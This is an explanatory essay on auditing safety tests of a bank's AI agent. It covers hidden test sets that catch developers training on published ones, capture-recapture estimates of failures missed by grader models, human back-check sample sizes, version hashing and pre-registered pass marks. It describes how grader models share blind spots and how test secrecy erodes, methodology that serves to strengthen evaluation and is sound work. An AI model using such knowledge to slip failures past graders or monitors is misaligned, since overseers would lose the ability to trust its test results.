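Hidden tests can reveal whether a developer has trained its model on the published ones. In an earlier example, training lowered a model's failure rate to 1% on the tool's published tests but only to 7% on other requests. That model would fail about 14 of 200 hidden tests, compared with 2 of 200 published ones. SecureBio keeps some of its biology questions hidden and regularly compares scores on them with scores on the questions it shares. It also plants marker strings in its tests so it can search for leaks, and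 gives developers only overall scores so they can't train on particular questions.

The organization that keeps the hidden tests should not sell anything to developers, or it will have the same conflict of interest as the data companies that rank their own customers. It also has to send the tests to the model, and if the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can record them. Hidden tests therefore become less secret with use and need replacing. The organization could publish the old tests once it has replaced them, so that outsiders can check that they were fair.

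A second grader model can then look for failures that the first one missed. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 100 genuine failures. The tool's grader catches 80 of them and an unrelated grader catches 90. If their mistakes are independent, they catch 72 of the same ones. An evaluator who doesn't know the true total can estimate it as

(80 × 90) / 72 = 100.

Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake from two separate catches. The evaluator could use it to estimate that the tool had missed about a fifth of the failures, provided a person confirmed that the flagged answers were failures.

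The method undercounts failures if the graders share a blind spot. Suppose neither can recognise ten of the failures, perhaps because both accept misinformation. The tool still catches 80 and the other grader 81, with 72 caught by both. The estimate is now (80 × 81) / 72 = 90, which leaves out the ten that neither can recognise.

Choosing an unrelated grader is therefore important, but a model's brand doesn't show which other companies' models were used to train it. The proposal *evaluator calibration disclosure standard* gives the example of StrongREJECT, a safety grader built on Google's Gemma model and trained on labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. A bank that picked it as a neutral alternative to an OpenAI grader would still have received verdicts shaped partly by OpenAI's model. The proposal would require evaluators to disclose a grader's identity, version, known limits and conflicts.

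### How many human back-checks are enough?

Only a reader outside the system can find failures that every grader misses. Suppose a toolmaker claims that its grader misses 10% of genuine failures, but the true figure is 20%. A back-checker reads a random sample of answers without seeing the tool's verdicts, finds n genuine failures and counts how many the tool passed. For a 5% risk of accusing an honest toolmaker and an 80% chance of catching this one, a standard approximation gives

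n = [(1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.842 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) / (0.2 − 0.1)]² ≈ 69.

The exact calculation gives 78 genuine failures, because failures come in whole numbers. The back-checker rejects the claim if the tool missed 13 or more of them. A grader as good as its maker claims would miss at least 13 about 4.5% of the time, and the worse one would do so about 81% of the time. Using about 110 genuine failures would raise the chance of detecting the worse grader to 90%. Both numbers are well below the 200 per model in the earlier example, because comparing one grader with a fixed claim takes less evidence than comparing how it treats two models.

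The back-checker must read many harmless answers to find 78 harmful ones.

| Share of answers that are genuine failures | Answers to read | Equivalent runs of 200 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 260 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 780 | 3.9 |
| 1% | 7,800 | 39 |

Reading only answers that the tool passed saves some work, since all the missed failures are among them. At a 10% failure rate, about 630 passed answers are enough.

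One bank could not do this alone with an ordinary run. If its 200 answers contained 20 failures, the back-checker would need to find at least five misses to reject the claim, and would have only a 37% chance of finding them. Four banks using the same tool with the same settings could reach 80 failures by pooling their back-checks. A regulator could organise this. Banks are unlikely to do it on their own because each would prefer the others to pay for the reading.

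The readers' mistakes can make an honest toolmaker fail the check. Of the 780 answers, 702 are harmless. If the reader wrongly calls 2% of these harmful, that adds about 14 false "misses" to the eight or so real ones expected from an honest grader. A second person should therefore confirm each alleged miss. If that person made the same kind of mistake at the same rate, but independently, fewer than one false miss would remain on average. On vague questions, such as whether the agent "agreed with" a risky plan, the two readers would tend to make the same mistakes, so they would need a precise written standard first.

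The back-checker should draw the random sample after the bank has handed over all its answers. Otherwise, the bank could improve the answers it knew the back-checker would read.

### Locked versions and fixed pass marks

A back-check is of little use if the tool or the agent has changed since the original test. The bank should record the versions of its agent, the grading tool, the grader model and the instructions, and keep every answer and verdict. It can give an outsider a cryptographic hash of these files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The outsider can later verify that the files are unchanged without having seen them at the start.

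OpenAI will switch off gpt-5 on 11 December, after which nobody outside the company will be able to rerun a grade that depended on it. Before then, the bank could have the old grader and its replacement grade the same answers to measure how much the change alone affects the score. A grader with openly published weights avoids the problem because anyone can keep a copy.

Before it sees any results, the bank should also settle the rest of the test's design, including the number of tests, the number of attempts at each attack and the pass mark. *independence and safeguards*, a page from a medical school at the University of Massachusetts, describes an assessment programme that locks its scenarios and scoring criteria before anyone reviews a system's answers.

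Medical trials suggest that requiring researchers to register their main outcome in advance can matter a great deal. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large trials of heart treatments funded by one American institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published after 2000, when registration was required, only two did. Treatments may also have become harder to improve on, so registration may not explain the whole change.

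A bank could register a target of 95% on 1,000 fresh tests, enough to make a lucky pass unlikely. If the agent failed, the bank could fix it, describe the fix and try again with new tests. It should also set separate limits for the worst failures, such as no leaked balances in 300 independent attempts, so that politeness can't make up for leaks. An agent that leaked a balance in 1% of attempts would have about a 5% chance of passing.
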